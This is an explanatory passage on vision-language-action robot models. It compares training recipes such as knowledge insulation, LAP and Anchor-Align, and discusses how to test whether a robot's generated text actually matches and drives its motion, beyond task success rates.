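Even with the FAST tokens, knowledge insulation did worse overall than ordinary fine-tuning. Dalal and colleagues suggest that training on the web questions competed with learning the details of a small set of tasks. Their model is also far smaller than Driess and colleagues' model, and it learned from much less varied robot data. The result is a reason for caution about using the recipe for small fine-tuning jobs, but it provides little evidence about π0.6 or π0.7.

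LAP, which trains the backbone to describe movements in sentences, came second to Anchor-Align on LIBERO-PRO. LAP did much better than knowledge insulation when objects swapped places, a test that models fail if they have memorized a path. Both LAP and Anchor-Align train language on the same robot images they use to train motion, and their results are consistent with this helping control.

Dalal and colleagues did not measure LAP's agreement. The comparison would be especially useful because LAP combines a separate action expert and a stop-gradient with matching descriptions of motion. A high score would mean that words and motion can agree even when the motion error never reaches the backbone. A low score would suggest that Anchor-Align also needs the gradients that LAP blocks.

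### π0.5, π0.7 and GR00T

Neither version of the paper gives an agreement score for π0.5, π0.7 or a GR00T model. The 14.3% figure can't be used for π0.5, because π0.5 learns subtask labels from robot images and gives its written subtask to the action expert, and both should raise agreement. A tester of π0.7 would have to decide whether to compare its motion with text from the separate high-level policy or with answers from π0.7's own backbone. NVIDIA's GR00T models normally produce no text, so a tester would first need to attach a working language head.

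Two 2026 papers also tested whether π0.5 follows the language it receives. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, by Grant, Zhao and Wang, reports that π0.5 completed a task in 96.7% of 30 trials when the instruction told it not to, compared with 86.7% with the normal instruction. In *LangGap*, π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original LIBERO tasks but only 21.4% of new ones that changed the instruction's meaning. When the new instruction named a different place to put the object, it failed in all 260 attempts.

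These results measure how well the robot follows instructions, not whether its motion matches the text the model generates. However, an arm that ignores a new target in the instruction might also ignore one in the subtask the model writes for itself.

### Why task success cannot settle the question

VLA-Adapter completes 61% of the LIBERO-PRO tasks, but its text agrees with its motion no more often than chance. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss the problem. *Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) argues more broadly that success rates alone don't show how well a robot model does each part of its job. It divides that job into semantic mapping, which identifies the objects and the goal, and physical action decision, which selects a movement that works given weight, friction and contact. A success may mean that the model does both parts well or only that the test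 resembles the training data, and a failure may come from either part.

They propose testing semantic mapping by changing the words while keeping the objects and required movements the same, and testing physical decision by changing the object's weight or surface while keeping the words the same. A request for "the heavier cup" could test both if the cups look alike. The tester would record separately whether the robot chose the right cup and whether it lifted the cup properly.

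Some current tests separate the two abilities at least partly, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue that none can. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) scores whether a robot attempts the right thing separately from whether it succeeds. Most of the models built on vision-language models attempted the right thing in 80% to 100% of cases but succeeded far less often. The cube test by Kachaev and colleagues keeps the movement nearly constant while the question changes, which is close to the first kind of test Chen and colleagues request. The mug test also distinguishes picking up the right mug from placing it.

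Their claim that the backbone cannot represent physical properties is also too strong for many current models. They base it on pretraining with still images and text, which never includes the result of pushing or lifting anything. But many backbones later learn from robot data through FAST tokens and motion gradients. Whether this teaches them enough about weight and friction is an open question that the proposed tests could help answer.

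These tests score only the robot's behaviour, whereas measuring agreement compares that behaviour with the robot's text. But a match doesn't show that the text influenced the motion. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for self-driving cars in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action, and they treat agreement between reasoning and action as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

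Researchers used 200 examples to compare the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The predicted path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. To test directly whether the reasoning influences the path, a tester could replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning and check whether the predicted path turns right.

Despite its high agreement, Anchor-Align could not pass such a test in its present form, because its action module never receives the direction word. Changing "left" to "right" in the text would not change the movement.
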